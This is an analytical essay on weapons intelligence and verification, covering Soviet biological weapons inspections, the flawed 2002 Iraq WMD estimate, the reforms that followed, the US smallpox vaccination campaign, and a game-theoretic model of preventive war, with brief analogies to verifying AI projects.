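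If CISSM is right, these were not intelligence errors. They still rely on the same difficulty, which is that a laboratory storing anthrax for study cannot easily prove that it does nothing else. A false accusation can do harm even when the people making it don't believe it. The Soviet government made false claims about American work to its own weapons scientists, and some probably took those claims as a reason to carry on.

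### What inspectors could settle

British and American diplomats confronted Moscow with Pasechnik's information in May 1990. Documents in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that in January the Soviet foreign ministry had proposed a little more openness about Sverdlovsk, but that the defence minister had blocked it. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

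Long negotiations led to the first foreign visits in January 1991. Soviet staff had memorised cover stories and hidden whatever they could move. But over three rounds of visits to seven sites, the last in 1994, British and American experts saw chambers for testing explosions and aerosols, buildings fortified with earth banks, and much heavier safety equipment than the stated research required. Staff also told them about work on smallpox. Unlike a fermenter, these things were hard to explain in a civilian laboratory, and the visits made the experts more suspicious.

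The visits confirmed much of what the defectors had said, but did not end the programme and could not show what was happening at sites that stayed closed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to stop, but he left the programme's generals in their posts. Russia had agreed that year to open its military laboratories, but its negotiators then demanded matching access to American medical laboratories overseas and agreement on every definition in advance. By 1996 the talks had failed.

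Inspectors did better in Iraq, where the UN Security Council had given them much stronger powers after the 1991 war. By 1995 they had collected enough evidence to force Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons. They could not prove that nothing remained, and American intelligence agencies later wrongly reported that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories. Inspectors of AI projects would face a similar limit, since a data centre that trains a medical model can also train one for cyberattacks.

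Some of the other disputes could have been settled with much less than a permanent inspectorate. A visitor to al-Shifa could have seen in an afternoon that it was a working medicine factory. Meselson's team used the victims' addresses and weather records to establish the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and could have done so in 1979 if the Soviet Union had allowed it. For yellow rain, investigators needed fresh samples, comparison samples from places with no reported attack, and several laboratories to test both without knowing which was which.

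The BWC still has no inspection system. Negotiators spent six years drafting one, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheats and might expose defence and commercial secrets. The visits to Soviet sites only partly support the first objection. Inspectors learned a great deal at the sites they reached, even with limited access, but Russia has never let foreign inspectors into the defence ministry's three main biological laboratories.

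## 1991 to 2007: how Iraq's weapons were estimated, and what the inquiries changed

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded five months later and found neither stockpiles of these weapons nor a revived nuclear programme. The agencies were partly reacting to their discovery in 1991 that they had greatly underestimated Iraq's weapons work.

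The WMD Commission's *Case Study* gives the fullest account of the error. It is the Iraq chapter of the report that the presidential commission, led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, published in March 2005. It compares the estimates with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion and reported under Charles Duelfer in 2004.

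### The surprise of 1991

In November 1990, two months before the Gulf War, the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. Iraq, whose Osirak reactor Israel had bombed in 1981, did have such a programme. It was working on several ways of enriching uranium and had come much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. The agencies also thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but it had made about 30,000.

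Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and its biological weapons at about the same time, because UN inspections had proved unexpectedly intrusive. But it did this in secret and kept documents and some equipment, so inspectors could never fill the gaps in its accounts. In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, defected, and Iraq then released a mass of documents. American analysts mainly noticed how much Iraq had been hiding, though the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that it had been more open from then on.

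The intelligence agencies did not assume the worst case at first. In 1997 they thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make the material for a bomb, and admitted that they could not tell whether that period had already begun. Inspectors left in 1998 after Saddam stopped cooperating, and the agencies noted that he now had a better opportunity to restart the nuclear programme. In December 2000 they still saw no sign that he had taken major steps to do so.

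In 2002 analysts still remembered 1991 and worried that they might be facing a similar surprise. They were right to give less weight to a search that found nothing than they had in 1990. But inspectors had since spent seven years in the country, destroying equipment and learning who had worked on what, so a large programme would have been harder to hide than before the Gulf War.

### The October 2002 estimate

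Senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate in September 2002, and the agencies wrote it in about three weeks instead of the usual several months. The table compares the estimate's main judgements, from the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002), with what investigators found after the war.

| Subject | Judgement | Confidence | Main evidence | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
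| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | Aluminium tubes | Programme ended in 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons, and a larger programme than before the Gulf War | High that it had weapons | Curveball's reports of mobile laboratories | Weapons destroyed in 1991 and 1992; no mobile laboratories |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably had 100 to 500 tonnes | High that it had weapons | Satellite photographs of trucks | Undeclared stockpile destroyed in 1991; no credible sign of new production |
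| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN range limit | High | Missile tests | Correct |

The agencies also wrote that Iraq was developing a small drone "probably intended" to spread biological agents. Air Force intelligence, which knew aircraft well, objected that the drone's size suggested reconnaissance, although the Air Force had been the most alarmed agency during the missile gap.

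The agencies had low confidence in their judgments about when Saddam would use such weapons, whether he would attack the United States itself, and whether he might share them with al-Qaeda. These questions mattered greatly to the case for preventive war.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy a very large number of tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy. The CIA thought they were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely to be bodies for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed with the Energy Department.

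The tubes had the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions as tubes that Iraq had used in that rocket and declared to inspectors in 1996. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center nevertheless judged them very unlikely to be for rockets, which made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges. The centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused, on the grounds that the tubes were for centrifuges.

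The CIA argued that the tubes were meant for centrifuges, citing the tight tolerances Iraq demanded, the high price it was willing to pay and the tubes' resemblance to some old centrifuge designs. The Energy Department answered that the tolerances were odd for centrifuges too, since the tubes would need substantial modification. The price, up to $17.50 a tube, was below the $19.27 an American manufacturer quoted for a less exacting version. Making one bomb a year with such tubes would have required 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges, and the department thought no country was likely to choose that route.

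All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and for many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) this was enough to conclude that Iraq meant to use them that way. But a part's possible use is weak evidence of the buyer's intent, particularly if the part also fits something he already makes. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story, which meant that nothing Iraq said afterward could count against the centrifuge theory.

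The Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, though it noted some inconsistencies. Shortly before the war, for instance, Iraq was accepting lower-quality homemade tubes for its rockets while still seeking high-quality ones abroad. The group attributed this to bureaucratic confusion and to engineers who tightened the specifications to look effective to a demanding boss.

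### The uranium claim

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq up to 500 tonnes of uranium concentrate. The CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador, to Niger to ask about the reported deal. A former prime minister of Niger told him he knew of no such contract, but recalled a 1999 meeting with Iraqis about "expanding commercial relations". He had taken the phrase to mean uranium, but had let the matter drop.

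The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate reported in its main text the claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa, but left it out of the key judgements and said that analysts could not confirm a purchase. The State Department's intelligence bureau called the claim "highly dubious". Later that month an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome the documents behind the claim. CIA analysts did not obtain copies for several months, during which the agency kept repeating the claim to officials who asked about it. On 28 January 2003 President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa.

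When the IAEA received the documents, it saw at once that they were forgeries. They had false signatures and wrong titles, and one referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium since 1991, and it found a record of Iraq turning down an offer from a Ugandan businessman. Britain did not retract its claim, and in July 2004 a British inquiry under Lord Butler called the claim well founded, based on other intelligence.

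### Curveball

The biological judgement depended on an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had asked for asylum in Germany. He said Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories and that an accident at one of them had killed 12 people in 1998. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the DIA, which distributed almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let American officers interview him. The DIA's human intelligence service did not try to vet him because it saw itself as a "conduit".

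Analysts found his technical descriptions plausible and called him "credible" in the NIE. They apparently meant only that such laboratories could work, but a reader would have thought they meant he was reliable. By then the CIA had several reasons to doubt him. An American officer who met him in May 2000 thought he had a hangover, and in 2001 the Germans described him as out of control. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route he said the laboratories used, but analysts suggested it might be a temporary structure put there to deceive them.

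The other support was weak. Three more sources had each supplied one report of mobile facilities. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, so it went into the NIE. Another took back his story in 2003.

The CIA officer who ran relations with the Germans said one of them warned him over lunch in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be inventing things. He said he raised the problem with the agency's director, George Tenet, and its deputy director, John McLaughlin, shortly before Secretary of State Colin Powell used the material at the United Nations on 5 February 2003. Both men disputed this. The WMD Commission was confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but not that he had heard them in full. It found no evidence that anyone told Powell.

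Iraqi records and interviews discredited Curveball's account after the war. He had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began, and he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports in May. It thought he had lied to get asylum. The CIA at first took two trailers that troops found in 2003 for the laboratories he had described, but they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

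### How weak evidence added up

The chemical weapons estimate rested largely on a series of inferences. Satellite photographs from the spring of 2002 showed tanker trucks at ammunition depots, of a type that had accompanied chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were moving chemical weapons. From the number of shipments, they inferred that the army already had such weapons in its supply system, and from this they inferred that Iraq had resumed production within the past year. They did not carry the doubt from one step into the next. If each of the three steps had a 70% chance of being right (an invented figure), the chance that all were right would be about 34%.

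The analysts had also misread the satellite photographs. Coverage of suspected weapons sites had more than doubled between 2001 and 2002, but they did not know how much it had increased. Some of the activity may have seemed new only because more photographs were being taken. A review after the war concluded that the trucks in the photographs were probably doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

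Each weak case also made the others look stronger. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had little of a programme, until Curveball's reports pushed them back. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding germ weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too. The inference was reasonable, but Curveball had invented his account, which was now supporting both the biological and the chemical judgements.

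Without the tubes, the CIA and the DIA would not have concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from other purchases, the movements of scientists and the uranium reports, which the other agencies found insufficient. The NIE recorded this as agreement. Anyone who accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and the CIA's view of everything else would have reached the State Department's dissenting view that the evidence did not add up to a compelling case.

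The evidence that ended the missile gap had come from separate sources. In 2002, much of the evidence looked convincing only to someone who already believed that Iraq was hiding weapons. Allied intelligence services had been sharing reports, and sometimes analysis, without naming their sources, so their agreement looked more independent than it was.

### How the caveats disappeared

The classified key judgements did include the State Department's dissent and an admission that the agencies lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of Iraq's weapons programmes. But a more telling admission, that the agencies knew even less about Iraq's nuclear work than they had before the Gulf War, came on page 13, after two statements that the nuclear programme had restarted.

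The public version was blunter. The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, which became "Iraq has continued" in the CIA's public paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The White House had asked for the public paper in May 2002, before anybody had ordered an NIE, and the two documents were then written at the same time. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* underlines everything that was in the secret key judgements but not in the public ones. Outsiders could not compare the two until the White House released excerpts of the NIE in July 2003. A year later, the National Security Archive (2004) obtained a copy of the whole estimate, in which only 14 of 93 pages had any text.

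Officials left out still more of the doubt in their speeches. Tenet told senators in September 2002 that "we know" Iraq could make germ weapons in mobile units. Powell spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove doubtful material from his UN speech. He still used Curveball's claims and a report from the known fabricator, which stayed in because the DIA official at two of the preparatory meetings did not realise whose it was.

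A British government dossier from September 2002 said that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining that the underlying intelligence report probably referred to short-range battlefield munitions. The Butler inquiry criticised this omission. It also found a tendency to overreact to past errors, which risked letting worst-case estimates lose their caveats and become the prevailing wisdom.

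American analysts told the WMD Commission that they had leaned towards worst-case analysis in the NIE because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. That was a sound reason to issue gas masks, but readers deciding whether to go to war needed to know what was likely, and the NIE did not disclose that it leaned towards the worst case. It could have included a warning, as CIA counterterrorism analysts had done when they plainly labelled a paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda as an aggressive attempt to find links between the two.

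### What the inspectors found

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. Hans Blix led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and Mohamed ElBaradei's IAEA handled the nuclear inspections. Blix's teams made more than 700 visits to about 400 sites before they left in March 2003. They found a small number of empty chemical rocket warheads, and missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq began to destroy under their supervision. They found no stockpiles and no active programme.

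The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a 'Curveball'* points out that the inspectors had extraordinary access and were not finding weapons where American agencies had said they were. ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March that his inspectors had seen no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme.

This changed few officials' minds. The NIE had named a vaccine institute at Amiriyah as a suspected germ weapons plant, and when inspectors found nothing there, American analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience in the face of Iraqi deception. The CIA also rejected the IAEA's conclusion about the tubes. Sceptics could also quote Blix, who said in January that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. Iraqi cooperation improved after that.

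When inspectors found nothing, that should have counted as stronger evidence against some suspected weapons than others. They could have missed a few litres of anthrax however many inspections they made, but a centrifuge plant with thousands of machines, or hundreds of tonnes of chemical agent moving around the army's depots, would have been much harder to hide. The inspections also gave the intelligence agencies a way to check their sources, since an informant who names a site where inspectors find nothing deserves less trust about the next one.

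Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, is puzzled that neither the American nor the British agencies revised their estimates in the last month before the war. He conjectures that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers knew war was coming whatever they wrote, and that they stopped doing serious work on the question. He also thinks that further inspections would have come closer to exposing Saddam's "bizarre double game", but could never have proved that he had disarmed.

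### Whether better analysis would have got it right

The Iraq Survey Group attributed Saddam's behaviour to two conflicting aims. He wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, so he got rid of the weapons, but he also wanted to look strong at home and abroad, so he let people believe he had them. Perhaps six or seven senior officials knew he had decided to halt the programmes. He did not tell his generals until December 2002, and some still did not believe it. The group also found that he meant to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions had ended, so analysts had judged his ambitions more accurately than the weapons he held.

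In 12 years, American intelligence agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam Hussein had destroyed the weapons. One informant came close to suggesting it, saying that Iraq would never admit to having none because that would be suicidal in the Middle East. Collectors tended to treat such reports as disinformation.

In his 2010 book *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less confident but would not have reversed their conclusion. He thought hidden weapons were still the most plausible explanation for the evidence analysts had, given Saddam's history and his obstruction of inspectors. In a later article, he added that few people would have noticed the same faults in the estimates if Saddam had had active programmes. The commissioners largely agreed with Jervis. They thought the agencies should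 have been "less wrong" and more open about how little they knew.

This seems right for the chemical and biological weapons, where nobody had good evidence that Iraq had destroyed its stocks. It is less convincing for the nuclear programme. The State Department's analysts worked from much the same intelligence and came closer to the truth, and a set of Italian rocket drawings would have helped to settle the technical dispute over the tubes.

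Lower confidence might have had little effect on the decision, because under Dick Cheney's rule a government would act the same way whether its analysts put the chance of hidden weapons at 90% or 40%.

### The dispute over political pressure

The commissioners found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgement, and the analysts all told them it had not. The Senate Intelligence Committee had reached the same view in July 2004, and Butler's inquiry found no deliberate distortion in Britain. But the American commissioners acknowledged that they had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence (quoted in SourceWatch, *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*). The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that this left a basic question open. The commissioners wanted policymakers to push the agencies harder, but too much pushing from the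 White House might have been the problem.

A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2004) held that the shift between older estimates and the NIE "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Rovner (2012) goes further and blames the flawed estimates on a complete collapse in relations between intelligence agencies and policymakers. He argues that pressure changed how the agencies used their worst-case scenarios.

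The timing suggests that the errors did not start with pressure. Curveball's reports had raised the biological estimate in 2000, under President Clinton, and the CIA had formed its view of the tubes before September 11. Pressure could more easily explain why the language hardened in 2002. An Energy Department analyst told the commission that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. He also denied that anyone had pressed the department to agree. Both statements can be true, so interviews with analysts cannot settle whether pressure played a part.

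Pressure to conform also came from inside the CIA. An analyst who argued in late 2003 that Curveball was a liar had to leave his unit after his director accused him of "making waves". In an April 2004 survey, 17% of the staff in that unit said some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views. The figure was 23% across the CIA's analytical branch, so the problem was not limited to Iraq.

The errors in the NIE may not have caused the war. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* notes that neither Bush nor Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, read the whole estimate at the time, and that the public campaign for war had begun before the agencies wrote it.

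### The reforms

Some repairs came quickly. The DIA began attaching warnings to the original reports of known fabricators, and agencies that supplied human sources for an NIE now had to vouch for them. In September 2004 the CIA introduced fuller descriptions of its informants. (It had described Wilson, a former ambassador, only as a contact with "excellent access" and no established record.)

In December 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies and required the agencies to arrange for alternative analysis. The commissioners wanted groups with a licence to be "troublesome". They thought the flaw in the 1976 Team B exercise was that it argued only for a harder line, and they said the new groups should not do the same.

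The main change in method was Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the new director of national intelligence issued in June 2007. It required analysts to describe how reliable their sources were, express their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier judgements. A 2015 revision defined terms by probability, with "likely" meaning a 55 to 80 percent chance and "almost certain" 95 to 99 percent. Under these rules, the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate would have had to state that its claim about mobile laboratories rested mainly on one man whom American officers had not been able to question. The directive does not apply to politicians, who can still present a "likely" judgement as certain.

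There is less evidence that the standards made estimates more accurate. They mostly govern how analysts argue and present a judgement, and a well-argued judgement can still be wrong. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review by former senior intelligence officers, had warned that quality would improve only through fundamental changes "at the grass roots level".

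In November 2007 the agencies reversed their view of Iran and judged with high confidence that it had stopped designing nuclear weapons in 2003. The IAEA later found that Iran's coordinated weapons effort had ended by about then, which broadly supports their judgment. But the estimate brought a new accusation of bias. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) reports that the continuing controversy over Iran convinced some observers that the agencies were deliberately trying to constrain policy.

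Early in 2022 the agencies correctly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, but they wrongly expected Kyiv to fall quickly. The second forecast, like the Iraq estimate, was a judgement about a rival's strength, and the standards had been in force for nearly 15 years when it was made. Neither forecast shows how much difference the standards made, because nobody knows what the same analysts would have written without them.

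## 2001 to 2003: from a small probability to a preventive war

The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons would not have settled whether to invade even if it had been correct, because the intelligence agencies had little confidence in their judgements about what Saddam Hussein would do with them. The Bush administration went to war in March 2003 partly because two attacks in the autumn of 2001 had changed how it treated uncertain threats.

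The first was September 11. A week later, somebody began posting letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. At the time, the letters made a germ attack by a foreign enemy look much more likely, and Dick Cheney set out his one percent formula that November.

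### The National Security Strategy

The White House's *National Security Strategy* of September 2002 argued that terrorists and "rogue states" would attack without the usual sign, an army visibly mobilising, because they would use weapons that are easy to hide and deliver without warning. This was a real problem, because a government that acts only when it sees troops massing on a border would not act in time to stop a smuggled bomb.

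The 2002 National Security Strategy let the size of a threat make up for its not being imminent. "The greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction," it said, and the stronger the case for acting "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". But that phrase describes an enemy who has already decided to attack. In Iraq's case, the United States did not know whether the weapons existed or whether Saddam meant to use them, which is a much greater uncertainty than not knowing when or where an attack will come.

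The officials promised to weigh the consequences of their actions and to improve intelligence, but they did not say how likely a threat had to be. Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* points out that the policy covered rogue states even if they had no demonstrable links to global terrorism. According to Brookings' *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy*, the United States had used preventive force before, but making it a formal doctrine was new.

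President Bush applied the argument to Iraq in his "mushroom cloud" speech in Cincinnati on 7 October 2002. "We cannot wait for the final proof," he said (UPI 2002). But a government can learn a lot without final proof, and UN inspectors were about to return to Iraq. Bush also warned that Iraq could have a bomb within a year, but only if it made, bought or stole enriched uranium. Unless Iraq had found a supplier, a few months of inspections carried little risk.

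Bush also said in the speech that he would not "stake one American life on trusting Saddam Hussein", according to Baptist Press. Inspections did not require trusting him, and an invasion would risk many American lives and might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. The Cato Institute's *Attacking Iraq Worth Risking Smallpox* cites a warning from George Tenet that an American attack would remove Saddam's reason not to help Islamist terrorists.

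### The smallpox vaccination campaign

The administration was also preparing for a smallpox attack. Smallpox kills about 30 percent of those infected. The World Health Organization had declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, were supposed to keep the virus. Officials feared that Iraq or another hostile state also had it. When Bush announced a vaccination campaign on 13 December 2002, he said that the government knew of no imminent release but was "evaluating old threats in a new light", as the Institute of Medicine's *Smallpox and Smallpox Control in the Historical Context* records. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the evidence of smallpox in Iraq was weak.

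That June, the government's vaccine advisers had recommended vaccinating only designated response teams, which their chairman suggested could mean up to 20,000 people. They had weighed the known risks of the vaccine against a risk of attack that officials described as "low but not zero." According to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), Cheney reportedly wanted widespread vaccination because he doubted that health officials could vaccinate people fast enough once an outbreak had begun.

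In October the advisers raised their figure to 500,000, assuming that roughly 5,100 hospitals would each vaccinate about 100 staff. They reasoned that people with smallpox would go to the nearest emergency department, not to a designated hospital. But White House officials had already suggested the same number, and some people suspected that the advisers had been pressured. The government adopted 500,000 as its target for the first 30 days. It planned to offer the vaccine next to as many as 10 million more health and emergency workers, and finally to any members of the public who insisted on it.

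Vaccination began on 24 January 2003. After ten weeks, GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), a report by Congress's auditors, put the total at 31,297 people, about 6 percent of the target. The total reached 39,213 by the end of the year, according to the CDC's *Adverse Events Following Civilian Smallpox Vaccination*. In August 2004, five people received the vaccine.

*Adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States, January-October 2003* (2005) covers the first 37,901 volunteers. Doctors and others reported 100 serious adverse events, including 85 hospitalizations and three deaths. There were 21 cases of heart inflammation, which were unexpected given the historical data. A report does not show that the vaccine caused the illness, and the Institute of Medicine found that the heart attack deaths that alarmed volunteers in March 2003 were no more than normal for a population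 of that size. Still, at the same rate of reporting, vaccinating 10 million people would have produced about 26,000 serious reports.

The heart problems hurt the campaign, but it was already failing before they came to light. Health departments were vaccinating 3,000 to 5,000 people a week, while the target required well over 100,000. Many hospitals had decided not to take part, and people injured by the vaccine had no federal compensation plan until Bush signed one into law on 30 April.

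The deeper problem was that officials never properly explained the reasons for the campaign. In two surveys of mostly emergency department staff in late 2002, 61 and 73 percent said they were willing to be vaccinated. The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* describes how that support failed to produce volunteers when people had to weigh the vaccine's known risk against an unknown risk of attack. One university health system decided to vaccinate only if a case appeared anywhere in the world, the government told it of a serious risk, or someone found the virus outside the two official laboratories.

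That was a sensible form of worst-case planning. Vaccination within three days of exposure prevents smallpox or makes it much milder in most people, so a country with vaccine in stock and trained staff can wait for better evidence. The CDC itself later said that 50,000 vaccinated workers might be enough. The larger campaign took staff from other work. In a March 2003 survey, 79 percent of local health agencies said it had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism, and some agencies delayed childhood immunisations.

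Nurses and doctors could refuse a precaution if nobody showed them the evidence for it. Congress could also have refused to authorise the use of force against Iraq, but it gave its approval within two weeks of receiving the October estimate.

### How the burden of proof moved to Iraq

A government that wants to start a war would normally have to show that the threat is real, but there was a legal reason to put the burden of proof on Iraq. The 1991 UN ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its banned weapons and destroy them under supervision, and it had lied to inspectors for years. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply and 30 days to produce a full declaration. Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages and said it had no banned weapons.

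The accounts had large gaps. For example, Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed the 8,500 litres of anthrax it admitted having made. Hans Blix told the Council in February 2003 not to jump to the conclusion that missing items existed, though he could not rule it out. Bush had taken a harder line in January, telling Congress that it was up to Iraq to show where it was hiding its weapons. A country with no weapons could not do that, and Iraq could not easily prove that it had none because it had destroyed its weapons in secret.

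Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence of guilt. Suppose a government starts with a 50% belief that Iraq has the weapons. Suppose also that Iraq would certainly fail to account for everything if it had hidden weapons, and would fail 90% of the time if it had none, because its records were so poor. Failure should then raise the government's belief only to about 53%.

Requiring Iraq to prove that it had disarmed was reasonable as a condition for lifting sanctions, because its past conduct justified suspicion and the Security Council could keep restrictions in place while doubts remained. It was a much worse basis for an invasion, because an invasion is hard to undo and the missing paperwork did not show whether Iraq still had banned weapons.

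### Why a rational state might attack by mistake

A government can attack an unarmed country without having panicked or lied. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) uses a mathematical model to explain why, and applies it to the invasion of Iraq. The model starts from the fact that large, rapid shifts in power usually come from a decision to arm. If a rival's decision is perfectly visible, the threat of war is enough to deter the rival from arming, and there is peace. If the rival can arm in secret, it may be tempted to do so and reveal the weapon only once it is finished. Its adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the rival is arming.

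A simplified version of their argument has a strong state and a weaker rival. The terms are:

- *G*, what the rival gains if it finishes the weapon
- *k*, what it costs the rival to try
- *p*, the chance that the strong state detects an attempt
- *L*, what a finished weapon would cost the strong state
- *C*, what a preventive attack would cost the strong state, which is less than *L*

The strong state attacks whenever it detects a programme. That threat is enough to keep the peace if

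(1 − *p*) × *G* ≤ *k*.

In words, the rival's chance of escaping detection, multiplied by its gain, must be no more than the cost of trying. (This leaves aside the damage an attack would do to the rival, which would make arming less tempting.) If the condition fails, the strong state also has to consider attacking when it has detected nothing. It gains by doing so if

*q* × *L* > *C*,

where *q* is the chance that the rival is arming even though nobody has detected it.

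Suppose that *G* is 40, *k* is 5, *L* is 100 and *C* is 20. With a 90% chance of detection, the rival expects to gain only 0.1 × 40 = 4 from an attempt that costs 5, so it does not arm and there is no war. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected gain is 20, and the rival will arm if it thinks the strong state attacks only when it has evidence. But if the strong state always attacked, the rival would have no reason to arm and every attack would be a mistake. So neither side can follow a predictable policy.

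In equilibrium, the rival arms a third of the time. When the strong state has detected nothing, the chance of a hidden programme is 20%, which makes attacking and not attacking equally good for the strong state. It attacks in three-quarters of these cases, and four in five of those attacks hit a country that is not arming.

This gets worse when the attacker loses less by going to war. If *C* falls to 10, an attack breaks even at a 10% chance, and nine in ten attacks made without evidence are mistaken. Debs and Monteiro reach the same general result, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target states that are not arming. This helps explain why a country as powerful as the United States would attack one as weak as Iraq on ambiguous evidence. It doesn't justify Cheney's formula, since the strong state in the example would not attack over a one percent chance.

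The simplified model treats the chance of detection as fixed, but in early 2003 inspectors were raising it every week. In the example, raising it from 50% to 90% removes the reason for war. A state considering an attack on a rival's AI project would have the same reason to improve its information first.

The strong state also has only two choices here, to attack or do nothing. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a state that can use limited containment against a rising rival. Containment makes the rival's cooperation more believable, which can avert a preventive war even when power is shifting quickly. The simplified model also has no third party, such as the regional enemies Saddam was trying to bluff.

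Above all, the argument assumes that leaders judge their own uncertainty well. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, argues that leaders and their advisers often treat their information as more precise than it is, especially when they make estimates without senior diplomats. A government that overestimates *q* or underestimates *C* can apply the model correctly and still fight a war that the model would rule out given accurate estimates.

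### The case for the war, and what it cost

The war's defenders have a stronger argument than the failure to find stockpiles suggests. Sanctions were weakening, and the Iraq Survey Group estimated that Saddam's government had raised about $11 billion by evading them. He still wanted to rearm once sanctions ended. He had invaded two neighbours, and the coalition that drove him out of Kuwait in 1991 might not have risked it if he had had a nuclear weapon. Inspectors were back in Iraq largely because an American army was gathering on its border, and the army could not stay there indefinitely.

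These were strong reasons to keep Iraq under control and to doubt that the old sanctions would do it, but they concerned what Saddam might do years later. In March 2003 the United States could have allowed several more months of inspections and then pressed for permanent monitoring. If that had failed, it could still have invaded, though it might have had to gather its forces and allies again.

The decision also depended on a very low estimate of the war's cost. In late 2002 Mitch Daniels, the White House budget director, expected the war to cost $50 billion to $60 billion. By 2014 the Congressional Research Service estimated the cost at $815 billion, roughly 15 times as much, excluding most future costs of veterans' care. If a 10% chance of a hidden nuclear programme had been just enough to justify the war at the expected price, even certainty would not have justified it at 15 times that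 price.

About 4,500 American troops died. Iraq Body Count, which compiles reported deaths, has recorded more than 185,000 Iraqi civilians killed since the invasion. A household survey published in *PLOS Medicine* in 2013 estimated 405,000 extra deaths from all causes by 2011, with a range of 48,000 to 751,000. Insurgents, militias and later Islamic State killed many of these people, and Saddam would have killed some Iraqis had he stayed in power. But Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, which built its strength fighting the occupation. In the model, *C* is the cost to the attacker alone, so it excludes Iraqi deaths.

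The war's effect on other countries' weapons is harder to judge. Its defenders often credit the invasion for Libya's agreement in December 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical programmes. Fear of invasion may well have helped, but Libya had been trying to get out of sanctions for years, and that October the United States and its allies had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Fear may also have helped persuade Iran to halt weapon design that year, though Iran went on to enrich uranium.

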